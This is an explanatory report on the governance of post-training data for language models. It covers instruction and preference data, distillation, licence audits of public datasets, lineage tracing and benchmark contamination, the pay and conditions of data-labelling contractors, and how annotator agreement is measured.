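# Governance of Post-Training Data: Human Feedback, Instruction Examples and Model-Generated Data

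## What post-training data is and how it differs from pretraining text

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it in stages, using different data in each. The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus, which comes mostly from the web, books and code. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can reproduce grammar, facts and many skills, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because many web pages list questions together.

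Post-training data is the data developers use after pretraining to shape how the model answers and behaves. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It still trains by predicting the next token, but on a much smaller dataset made for this purpose.

Training on judgements comes next. People or models compare two or more answers to the same prompt and note which is better, and these notes are preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns from the notes to give any answer a score $r$. Most developers assume that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

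$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

so that a lead of one point means A wins about 73 percent of comparisons. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Where software can check an answer, as in arithmetic or code, the check can replace the judge.

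Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) documented the whole sequence for a family of open models in *Tülu 3*. They used 939,344 prompts for SFT and 354,192 preference records for DPO, then ran reinforcement learning with a fixed reward for each answer that a program confirmed as correct. Such openness was rare. In November 2024, no developer had released the post-training data for any of the fifty top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Companies also tend to repeat preference training. The newsletter Interconnects counted six rounds for Meta's Llama 3.1.

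### Four kinds of record

One invented question can illustrate all the main types of post-training record: "A rail ticket costs 60 euros after a 20 percent discount. What was the full price?"

An instruction example pairs that prompt with an answer to imitate, such as "75 euros. The discount leaves 80 percent of the full price, and 60 divided by 0.8 is 75." A paid worker may have written both, but today the prompt more likely came from a person, a web forum or a model, and the answer from a model.

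A preference pair adds a second answer and a judgment of which answer is better. A worker or a user writes the prompt, a model (often the one being trained) writes both answers, and a paid annotator or another model judges them. Suppose the second answer is "It was 75 euros." Both answers are correct, but the judge prefers the longer one, which shows the working. Training on this pair teaches the model to favor showing its working, though another judge could reasonably have preferred the short answer.

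Dialogue data consists of conversations with several turns. For example, a user asks a chat service for the price of a discounted ticket, and the model answers 75 euros. She then writes that the discount was 25 percent and that the ticket is for her son Daniel, who has a disability card. The model corrects the price to 80 euros and asks whether the card brings a further reduction. The user and the model each wrote their own side of this conversation, but nobody asked Daniel whether information about him could be included. In other dialogue datasets, paid workers or volunteers write the users' side, and sometimes both sides.

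A worked solution written by a stronger "teacher" model keeps the prompt and replaces the short answer with a long chain of reasoning: "Let the full price be x. Then 0.8x = 60. Adding 20 percent to 60 gives 72, but 20 percent off 72 is 57.60, so that is wrong. x = 75. Check: 75 minus 15 is 60." The question may come from a contest website, from a model that turned a textbook page into exercises, or from a model with no source text. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared 62 question sources of these three types and found no clear advantage for any type. On mathematics, a model-written set scored 58.8 and a human-written set 58.5.

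### Distillation

Training a model on another model's solutions is a form of distillation, in which a student model is trained on the outputs of a teacher model. Those outputs can be the teacher's text or the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens.

Suppose the teacher has written "The full price was" and gives the next token a probability of 0.7 for "75", 0.2 for "€" and 0.1 for "seventy". If the developer has only sampled text, the student sees whichever token the teacher happened to pick, say "75", and learns to make that token more likely. If the developer has the full distribution, the student learns all three numbers at once, including how the teacher ranks the options it did not use. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, sets out the two objectives. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p$ for the student's, $s$ for the prompt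 and $u$ for the text, the full-probability loss is

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q(k \mid s, u_{<j})\,\log p(k \mid s, u_{<j})$$

where $j$ runs over positions and $k$ over the whole vocabulary. The loss from a sampled text $\hat u$ keeps one term per position:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j} \log p(\hat u_j \mid s, \hat u_{<j})$$

The second formula is the ordinary SFT loss, so a developer who fine-tunes on a downloaded file of model answers is distilling, even if they call it something else. If the developer samples text at random from the teacher's probabilities, the average of the second loss over many samples equals the corresponding average of the first. A large set of samples therefore carries much of the information in the teacher's full distribution.

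Training on a teacher model's full probabilities requires close access to the teacher and often a tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) that both models share, whereas training on its text requires only the ability to send prompts and save the replies. Anyone can copy the resulting file of text.

In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text instead, and the teacher rates each token. The purpose is to train the student on its own mistakes. A student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice in recovering from its own errors, and small errors compound over a long answer. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models that use teacher-student methods of this kind. Because the text is generated during training, there may be no fixed dataset for an outsider to inspect.

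Student models learn more than correct answers from their teachers. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca, an early student model, on text from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and it gave shorter answers than ChatGPT because its teacher did. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a student can also pick up from a teacher's reasoning how it splits up problems, expresses doubt, formats text and decides when to stop. These habits are visible in the text, but some traits also pass through data unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning. The model that performs best is not always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the target tests.

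### How the datasets grew, and who writes them now

To build Alpaca, Taori and colleagues started from 175 human-written examples and had text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more for under $500. Lambert estimates that Alpaca has about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 about 500 million, and OpenThoughts3, a set of 1.2 million worked solutions from Guha and colleagues, about 10 billion. Most of the increase from Tülu 3 to OpenThoughts3 comes from longer examples. An Alpaca example averages around 200 tokens, while an OpenThoughts3 example averages more than 8,000 because it includes the reasoning. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an SFT run of up to three passes over 40 billion tokens, about three quarters of them from agentic coding (tasks in which a model works through a software job step by step).

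Even these sets are small compared with a full training corpus. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. OpenThoughts3 would be at most a thousandth of that, and Alpaca at most a millionth.

Growth this fast was possible only with model-written text. According to Interconnects in 2024, the old rule of thumb was 10,000 good instructions and 100,000 preferences, all from people. That no longer holds for instruction examples. Lambert judges that models now write better answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. In the Tülu 3 mix, for example, only 16,632 of the SFT prompts, under 2 percent, come from the volunteers of the OpenAssistant project and the expert workers behind the No Robots dataset. GPT-4o wrote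 around 30 percent of the prompts, in most cases while assigned one of about 250,000 personas, and GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers. Most of the rest came from users' chats and existing public datasets, which also contain model-written text.

Preference data is a more mixed case. Lambert writes that one human judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. Model labels do about as well in academic tests, yet the leading companies still buy human ones and treat them as an advantage over competitors. Lambert's explanation is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while a judge model is consistent but biased. Noise averages out over many labels, but a consistent bias remains, and the model trained on them learns it.

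Developers also still use people where someone has to establish the right answer, as in building tests, and where models can't do the task reliably. OpenAI hired experienced professionals to create examples of real office work for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

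### Pretraining text and post-training data compared

Pretraining and post-training have begun to overlap, as several laboratories now mix reasoning and instructions into pretraining. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, takes this furthest. Its models learn in a single stage, with no fine-tuning afterwards, from SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text (text that models wrote or rewrote) based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. For questions of ownership and oversight, it is therefore more useful to ask who made a piece of data than at which stage a developer used it. OpenAI's summary reports data from every column below for a single model.

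| | Pretraining text | Human-made post-training data | User-made post-training data | Model-made post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Web crawls, books, code | Paid workers, hired professionals, volunteers | People's chats with a model | A model's answers, judgements or rewrites |
| Claimants to ownership | Authors, publishers, website owners | The commissioning company, its suppliers, sometimes the workers | Users and the chat service | The teacher's developer, the person who prompted it, authors of source texts |
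| Quality control | Automatic filters, removal of duplicates | Written guidelines, training and review of workers | Selection of useful chats, removal of personal details | Answer checks, judge models, removal of duplicates |
| Legal status | Copyright disputes; opt-outs for website owners | Work contracts and dataset licences | Terms of service and privacy law | Providers' terms of use; unsettled copyright |

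One record can belong in more than one column. The conversation about Daniel's ticket contains a user's words, a model's words and a third person's medical situation. Two kinds of record-keeping therefore matter. Provenance records where a piece of data came from, who made it and on what terms. Lineage records the chain of earlier datasets and models it was derived from. Alpaca had a short lineage but still carried two restrictions: the non-commercial licence of LLaMA, the Meta model it was built on, and OpenAI's ban on using outputs to build competing models. Lambert and colleagues had to trace the parts of composite datasets by hand to check their licences. They left out ShareGPT, a popular collection of ChatGPT conversations, because the users who posted the conversations had never agreed to let them be used for training.

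Quality control differs in method as well as effort. Filtering removes examples by rule, by classifier or by a judge model. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that it can discard as much as 90 percent of raw web text. The trillions of tokens that remain are too many for anyone to read. A post-training set is small enough for people to inspect part of it, and software can test mathematical answers directly. But such tests may help less than expected. Guha and colleagues tried numerous ways of filtering out bad answers, and none significantly improved the student model. They measured performance in mathematics, code and science, so their result does not show whether filters prevent unwanted behaviour.

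### Why a small dataset matters so much

A pretraining corpus contains rude and courteous text, and arguments on every side of most questions. Developers use post-training data to select which of these the model should produce. The example answers in this data appear in the same position in a conversation as the model's own answers will, so a refusal in the dataset directly trains the model to refuse.

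*It's All Training* includes an experiment that separates this effect from knowledge. The researchers trained two 600-million-parameter models only on existing documents, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Neither could produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers then fine-tuned both on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions, which added roughly 0.2 percent to the computation. Both models then answered in the proper form, but on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, they scored 24.0 and 25.6 percent, about what guessing would give. The small dataset had changed how they answered without making them better informed. These models are tiny, but Li and colleagues report a compatible pattern for reasoning, in which a few demonstrations can draw out strong performance only if the base model already has the skill.

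Post-training data has a similarly strong effect on refusals. About 12 percent of Tülu 3's SFT prompts concern safety or requests that a model should decline. After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 93.1 on the project's safety tests. Preference tuning lowered that to 87.2, and the last stage to 85.5, while the model's win rate on a test of general chat rose from 12.4 to 34.5 percent. Data and method changed together at each stage, so the scores don't show which was responsible, but safety behaviour clearly kept changing after SFT had instilled it. SYNTH's designers made a fifth of the questions in its main component call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, arguing that a model otherwise learns that every question has a confident answer.

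Developers also use model-generated data to train values into a model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a written list of principles, and developers train on the rewritten versions. A model also uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, which produces preference data. Ziems and colleagues object that this shifts decisions about values from the people who label data to whoever writes the principles and prompts the model that compares answers. However, many human-labelled preference datasets also rely on a very small pool of annotators.

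Regulation based on the amount of computation can miss all this. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) explain in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI use a threshold of one third of the training computation to judge whether modifying a model brings a provider's duties. They cite the criticism that techniques using negligible computation can substantially change a model's behaviour. The fine-tuning that taught the two PleIAs models to answer exam questions used about 0.2 percent of the training computation.

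## What audits of public datasets found about licences and origins

Developers can download thousands of datasets for fine-tuning models. Many are on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share models and data. Each dataset there has a page, called a dataset card, where the uploader can describe the contents and pick a licence label. Researchers have checked such datasets by comparing the labels with the creators' own terms and by tracing which datasets were used to build others.

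### The 2023 licence audit

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large audit of fine-tuning data. A team of legal and machine learning experts chose 44 collections, containing 1,858 datasets, because practitioners used them widely. The results therefore describe the popular datasets of 2023 rather than a random sample.

For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence reported in its paper, on Hugging Face, on the code-hosting site GitHub and on Papers with Code, a catalogue of research. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. They sorted the datasets into four groups: commercial use allowed, non-commercial only, academic only, and unspecified. If a dataset had several licences, they grouped it by the strictest one.

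The three sites showed no licence for around 70 percent of the datasets. After the manual search, only 31 percent remained without one. In more than two thirds of the cases where Hugging Face showed no licence, the annotators found one that the creators had stated elsewhere.

The audit's other headline figure, an error rate above 50 percent, needs more care. It counts a missing label as an error whenever the annotators found a licence. The paper's counts also allow a narrower calculation, which covers only the datasets that had a label:

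| Site | No licence shown | Site and audit agree, all datasets | Site and audit agree, datasets with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 67% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 46% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 86% |

On this narrower count, only Hugging Face's labels were wrong more often than right. The most harmful mistake is labelling a dataset as open to commercial use when its creators had ruled that out. Of the 462 datasets listed on Hugging Face as open to commercial use, 122 were mislabelled in this way, about one in four. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data. The researchers also counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, although it is disputed whether those terms bind people who did not generate the data.

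Of the datasets released in 2023, 61 percent were limited to non-commercial or academic use, compared with an average of 20 percent in earlier years. Model-written data was part of this change. About 45 percent of the restricted datasets were synthetic, compared with less than 14 percent of the others.

Licence labels were still unreliable three years later. For *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) looked for fine-tuning data that companies could safely use in commercial products. They rejected 45 of the 59 datasets they considered outside mathematics and coding, mostly because a proprietary model such as GPT-4 had written some of the content, whatever licence the dataset carried. They relied on what each dataset's card, code repository or paper disclosed, so a dataset whose builder did not disclose using GPT-4 would have passed.

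Licence restrictions also disappear when developers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the steps from a model to an application, developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that only 7.1 percent of the models on Hugging Face have their training datasets listed in their metadata, which makes it hard to check a model against its data.

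### One dataset under two licences

A correct label can still leave a user unsure what the licence permits. *Step-3.5-Flash-SFT* is a set of fine-tuning conversations from the Chinese company StepFun. In a copy that a user posted on Hugging Face, the dataset's card lists both Apache-2.0, which allows commercial use, and CC-BY-NC-2.0, which forbids it.

StepFun's card requires users to comply with both licences at once, rather than choose one. The two tags alone don't make this clear, because software authors sometimes offer two licences and let the user choose, and in other datasets each licence covers a different part. *SimCT* (2026) explains that CodeContests, a set of programming problems, has Apache-2.0 for its code and CC BY 4.0 for everything else.

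A downstream user can infer from this that commercial use is not allowed, because both licences would have to permit it. The user must also credit the source and keep the licence notices. A university group doing non-commercial research can use the data under those conditions.

The user can't infer where the conversations came from. The card doesn't name any source datasets or any model that wrote the answers, and each message's metadata field is empty in the examples shown. The licences also don't show that StepFun had the right to license everything in the set, since a licensor can only pass on rights it holds. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) points out that the database licence for FineWeb-Edu, a large web corpus, likewise doesn't replace the rights in the underlying pages. If StepFun's set contains material from a source with stricter terms, a user could obey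 both of the set's licences and still break those terms.

The model's licence doesn't show what conditions apply to its training data either. NVIDIA's page for StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash describes the model as ready for commercial use and mentions Apache-2.0 but no non-commercial licence. Whether a model inherits any conditions from its training data is an open legal question, but a developer who looked only at the model would not know that the question arises here.

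A dataset's overall licence can be more permissive than the licences on its parts. The Tülu 3 SFT mixture is released under ODC-BY, which mainly requires users to give credit, but according to *PreFT* (2026), some of its subsets are for non-commercial use only.

### Tracing datasets to their ancestors

A user who wants to find such hidden conditions has to know what went into a dataset, and what went into those sources in turn. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, built a map of these connections. They began with 83 popular text datasets for general use, mathematics, code and science, and had a group of language-model agents work backwards from each one:

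1. A program confirms that the dataset is on Hugging Face and works out when it first appeared. An agent then reads the card for links to papers, code and blog posts.
2. Other agents fetch those documents and strip out irrelevant material.
3. Tracing agents list the datasets that went into this one, ignoring any that the documents mention only as tests or comparisons. For each source they record how the builders used it, the supporting evidence and a confidence level.
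4. Another agent merges duplicates and matches informal names to Hugging Face entries. It discards impossible links, such as a source released after its supposed descendant. People review the links with low confidence.
5. Every newly found source goes through the same steps, until the agents reach datasets with no identifiable source or a release date before 2020.

The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links, each running from a source to a dataset derived from it. The links cover five kinds of derivation: copying records unchanged, rewriting the questions, keeping the questions and having a stronger model write new reasoning, using old records as seeds for new ones, and combining several sources.

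Mathematics datasets have the longest chains of source datasets, averaging 2.92 generations compared with 1.05 for general datasets. Builders often reuse the same few sources. The MATH dataset is a direct source for 19 others, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a direct source for 14. The chain behind the Tülu 3 mixture is eight generations long.

Because the agents worked from documentation, they could not find a source that a builder had left out or concealed. When a card said only that a dataset was "based on" another, the agents guessed the relation from context or recorded it as direct copying. The paper also gives no estimate of how many links are wrong, so the graph is better for finding leads than for settling a dispute about a particular dataset.

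### Hidden overlap

A developer who combines two datasets that share an ancestor may get the same records twice without knowing it. The dataset Fast-Math-R1-SFT, for example, included both OpenR1-Math-220k and Light-R1-SFTData, which already contained OpenR1-Math-220k. As a result, 5.3 percent of the records were redundant.

Li, Shang and colleagues found redundancy above 1 percent in 17 of the 83 starting datasets. They counted only exact matches of instruction, input and answer, so counting reworded duplicates would raise these figures. The highest rate was 46.48 percent, in open-instruct-v1. They attribute this to an older dataset, Self-Instruct, which is among its sources both directly and through Alpaca. That explanation looks incomplete, because a model wrote almost all of Alpaca's examples afresh and few exact copies could have come through it. A link in the graph shows that one dataset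 derives from another, but not how many records were copied.

Overlap also makes a collection less varied than its size suggests. To test this, the researchers sampled only from datasets with no known ancestors in the graph and removed duplicates. The resulting 570,000 instructions scored higher on two measures of diversity than sets twice as large, including OpenThoughts3. Some of that gap is expected, because OpenThoughts3 deliberately concentrates on reasoning problems. The researchers did not train a model on the new instruction set, so its practical benefit is unknown.

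### How benchmark questions spread

Sharing a source has a more serious effect when that source is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for testing models. If the questions end up in training data (contamination), a model can score well because it has memorised the answers.

Li, Shang and colleagues found that questions from TheoremQA, a benchmark of 799 questions about applying theorems, had passed from one dataset to the next. Open-Platypus contained 564 of them (71 percent). OpenHermes-2.5, which drew on Open-Platypus, contained 498, and AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which drew on OpenHermes-2.5, still contained 371 (46 percent). Some questions dropped out at each step, but nobody had removed them systematically.

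A training dataset can pick up benchmark questions from the datasets used to build it. Caco-1.3M contains 1,672 of the 4,406 questions in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level mathematics benchmark. Its builders did not add Omni-MATH directly, but they used two other datasets that included it. These questions make up just over 0.1 percent of Caco's 1.3 million records, so someone reading a sample would probably miss them. A model trained on the full dataset would still have seen 38 percent of the benchmark before being tested on it.

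Preference data has the same problem. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, contains 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In total, the researchers measured leaks from five benchmarks in 15 datasets (they report 19, but count some more than once). *OpenDataArena* (2025), an earlier analysis by several of the same researchers, suggests that leaks keep recurring because developers choose contaminated datasets as "high-quality" seeds for new ones.

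A dataset that descends from a benchmark is not necessarily contaminated. For example, the graph places LIMO and DeepMath-103K among the descendants of contaminated datasets, but neither is on the list of measured leaks. However, the search for exact matches would have missed reworded questions. The researchers also did not measure how much leaks raised any model's score.

Developers can also search their training data directly for leaked benchmark material. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combined 17 public datasets into about 9 million examples for fine-tuning Amazon's model of the same name, compared them with a list of benchmarks, and removed 4,187 examples. Of these, 3,321 overlapped with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line skills, and all of those came from one synthetic dataset.

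Such a search can find only questions from the benchmarks on its list. One of the 17 datasets was AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, in which Li, Shang and colleagues had found 45 of the 101 questions they checked from version 5 of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Amazon does not list LiveCodeBench among the benchmarks it checked for in its fine-tuning data, although it reports a score on version 6. Because the versions differ, it is unclear whether the leak affected that score. Tracing the dataset's origins would at least have given the team a reason to check for LiveCodeBench questions.

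### Why derived data loses its record

A crawler can save a web page's address along with its text. If a dataset builder later discards the address, an auditor can often recover it by searching for a distinctive sentence. Model-written text usually has no published original to find. An answer such as "75 euros. The discount leaves 80 percent of the full price" doesn't show which model wrote it, so if the builder doesn't record the model's name, later users may never find out.

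Reusing a dataset removes more of the record of its origins. Rewriting a question makes its source harder to find with a text search. Merging several datasets puts many sources under one new dataset card, often with a new licence. Builders also have reasons not to track sources. Mahari and colleagues mention the effort of crediting so many and the fear of attracting copyright claims. Even a complete list of teacher models would not reveal all the sources, because most leading developers keep their own training data secret. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on a model's output as adding a second layer of unknown sources.

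A few extra fields per record would prevent much of this loss. Baiamonte and colleagues store each example's source, whether they kept, translated or regenerated it, and which models they used.

Ziems and colleagues are more optimistic. They call the provenance of instruction data "relatively well-known" compared with that of pretraining data, because a single organisation usually assembles it, though they concede that synthetic data complicates this. The claim has some support. Amazon's team could name the models behind much of its data, and the lineage graph exists only because builders had described their sources somewhere. Even the 45 rejections by Baiamonte and colleagues partly support it, since most of those datasets had misleading licences but documented their use of a proprietary model.

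Knowing who assembled a dataset does not always reveal who wrote its contents. The origins of Dolly-15k are clear because the company Databricks had people write every example from scratch. The origins of the Tülu 3 mixture are less clear because, although its assembler is well known, it derives from eight generations of earlier datasets. These audits have not tested whether web text is worse documented than post-training data overall, as none applied the same measure to both.

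These audits cover only datasets that someone chose to publish, and the leading companies keep most of their post-training data private. A company might keep excellent internal records, or it might have merged the same contaminated public datasets as everyone else. Outsiders cannot tell which is true from the 70 percent figure for missing licences or the 15 contaminated datasets, because they have no sample of the private data to compare with them.

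## Evidence on human-made data: who produces it and how reliable it is

Workers, court cases and security notices reveal some of how companies obtain their private human-made data. A few public datasets that record each person's judgements help show how reliable such data is.

### From developer to reviewer

A developer often orders human-made data from a vendor such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor. The vendor recruits contractors to write or judge answers, and other contractors review the results.

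凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes one worker's path through this chain. Katya, who uses a pseudonym for fear of retaliation, had lost her marketing work to ChatGPT. After an AI interviewed her, Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours and then went to reviewers. Managers called the developer only "the client" and never explained the project's purpose. The project stopped two days after she started, and a manager later told the workers it was over.

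Developers want such checklists because software can test whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis is good. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's outline of Lambert's chapter, explains that a judge model can score answers against written criteria and use the scores as rewards in training. One contractor's criteria for good advertising copy can therefore affect far more training data than she could label herself.

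The workforce is large but works irregularly. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Mercor (2026) counts nearly five million experts, but only about 30,000 work in a given week, according to 凤凰网. The security news site Teiss puts Mercor's payments at more than 2 million dollars a day. These figures suggest that fewer than one in a hundred registered experts work in a typical week, and that those who do earn around 470 dollars a week on average. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different dates.

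### Pay and employment status

Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found a top rate of $400 an hour. In early December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For roles in law, medicine and finance, the median rate for US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

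Contractors may receive less than the advertised rate. Steve McKinney, who worked for Scale, sued the company in December 2024. He alleged that Scale promised 25 to 40 dollars an hour, then cut or refused payment when a task ran over its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). If pay stopped at the limit, someone who spent 90 minutes on a 60-minute task at 40 dollars an hour would earn about 27 dollars an hour. Workers who sued Surge AI alleged that it did not pay for the extensive training and tests required before a project, according to Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, also lists unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation among workers' complaints. These conditions could also affect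 the data, since a time limit gives people a reason to judge quickly.

McKinney mainly claimed that Scale had misclassified its workers as independent contractors, who have no right to minimum wage or overtime. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Scale denied liability but agreed to a settlement, described in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. The court gave preliminary approval to the settlement, which covers Californians who worked for Scale between December 2020 and February 2026 but does not determine whether they were employees. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Labor Department had dropped a separate investigation of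 Scale.

In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints over alleged surveillance of workers on Outlier, Scale's platform for more than 900,000 freelancers. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Reuters, describes allegations that up to 19 trackers follow workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Scale replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). No regulator had found wrongdoing when that article appeared in November.

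### Ownership and confidentiality

Employment status also affects who owns the data. Under US copyright law, an employer owns what employees write as part of their jobs, but a contractor generally keeps the copyright until signing it over. A vendor therefore usually needs a written transfer from each contractor before it can pass the rights to a client. The test of employment for copyright differs from California's test for wages, so a win for McKinney would not necessarily have changed who owned the data. A bare choice between two answers is probably too slight to be copyrighted, so vendors and clients have to protect it through confidentiality.

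Contractors can transfer rights only to material they own. Bindley (2026), in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, reports at least seven class actions against Mercor. Plaintiffs allege, among other things, that the models of Mercor's clients were trained on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor disputes the claims.

The lawsuits followed a security breach in March 2026, when attackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting software to AI models. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded contractors' personal information. Mercor described the effect on customer information as "very limited", which implies some effect. A hacking group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, including source code. According to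 Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach had also exposed customers' datasets. Such a leak could be valuable to competitors, because a vendor's instructions and checklists can show what a developer is trying to teach its models.

Published accounts conflict about which laboratories buy from which data suppliers. Mercor said in June that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it, but Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta had stopped working with the company. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale in June 2025, after OpenAI's competitor Meta took a 49 percent stake in Scale. Sixteen months later, Bot Mutiny's account of the noyb complaints still listed OpenAI as a Scale client.

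Lawsuits and press reports can establish that a practice was alleged or that it happened to someone, but not how common it is, because nobody outside the industry has a full list of workers or projects to sample from. People with grievances are more likely to sue or talk to reporters, while people who fear losing work may stay silent, so public accounts could overstate or understate a problem. Surveys that recruit workers through unions or online forums have the same weakness.

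### How researchers measure agreement

Researchers often judge the quality of labels by inter-annotator agreement: how often people who judge the same item independently give the same label. Suppose Ana and Ben compare the same 20 pairs of answers, each with one long and one short answer:

| | Ben prefers long | Ben prefers short |
|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers long | 13 | 3 |
| Ana prefers short | 2 | 2 |

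They agree on 15 of 20 pairs, so their raw agreement is 75 percent. But both usually prefer the long answer, so they would often agree even if their choices had nothing to do with the particular pair. Ana chooses the long answer 80 percent of the time and Ben 75 percent, which gives an expected chance agreement of

$$p_e = 0.80 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.65$$

Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement $p_o$ for chance:

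$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.75-0.65}{1-0.65} \approx 0.29$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The result depends on how the project records the labels. If it shuffles the answers and records "left" or "right", neither person is likely to favour a side, so chance agreement is about 50 percent and the same judgements give a kappa of 0.5. Agreement that comes from the shared preference for long answers then counts as real agreement.

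In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, the contractors who labelled training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group of contractors did so 77.3 percent of the time. In Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, the company's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63 percent of the time on average. If chance agreement was 50 percent, the kappas are about 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26 respectively. The projects used different answers and compared different people, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI had better workers.

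Another common check is to mix in "golden questions", whose answers the project already knows. This works for arithmetic, but *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that preference data usually has no correct label to check against.

### Noise in the labels

To turn agreement into an error rate, researchers have to assume that each pair has a right answer. If two people each find it with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

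$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 72.6 percent then means that each person is right about 84 percent of the time, and 63 percent means about 76 percent.

Published estimates of noise are in this range or higher. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives a rate above 20 percent for many datasets, though it relies on work from 2023. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, are noisy, compared with the 50 percent that would be wrong if labels were chosen at random. HH-RLHF has no answer key, so any estimate of its noise depends on which labels are assumed to be correct.

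Comparing ratings from the same person avoids this problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined pairs of very similar items that one person had scored from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 20 percent of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, and 36 percent in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings.

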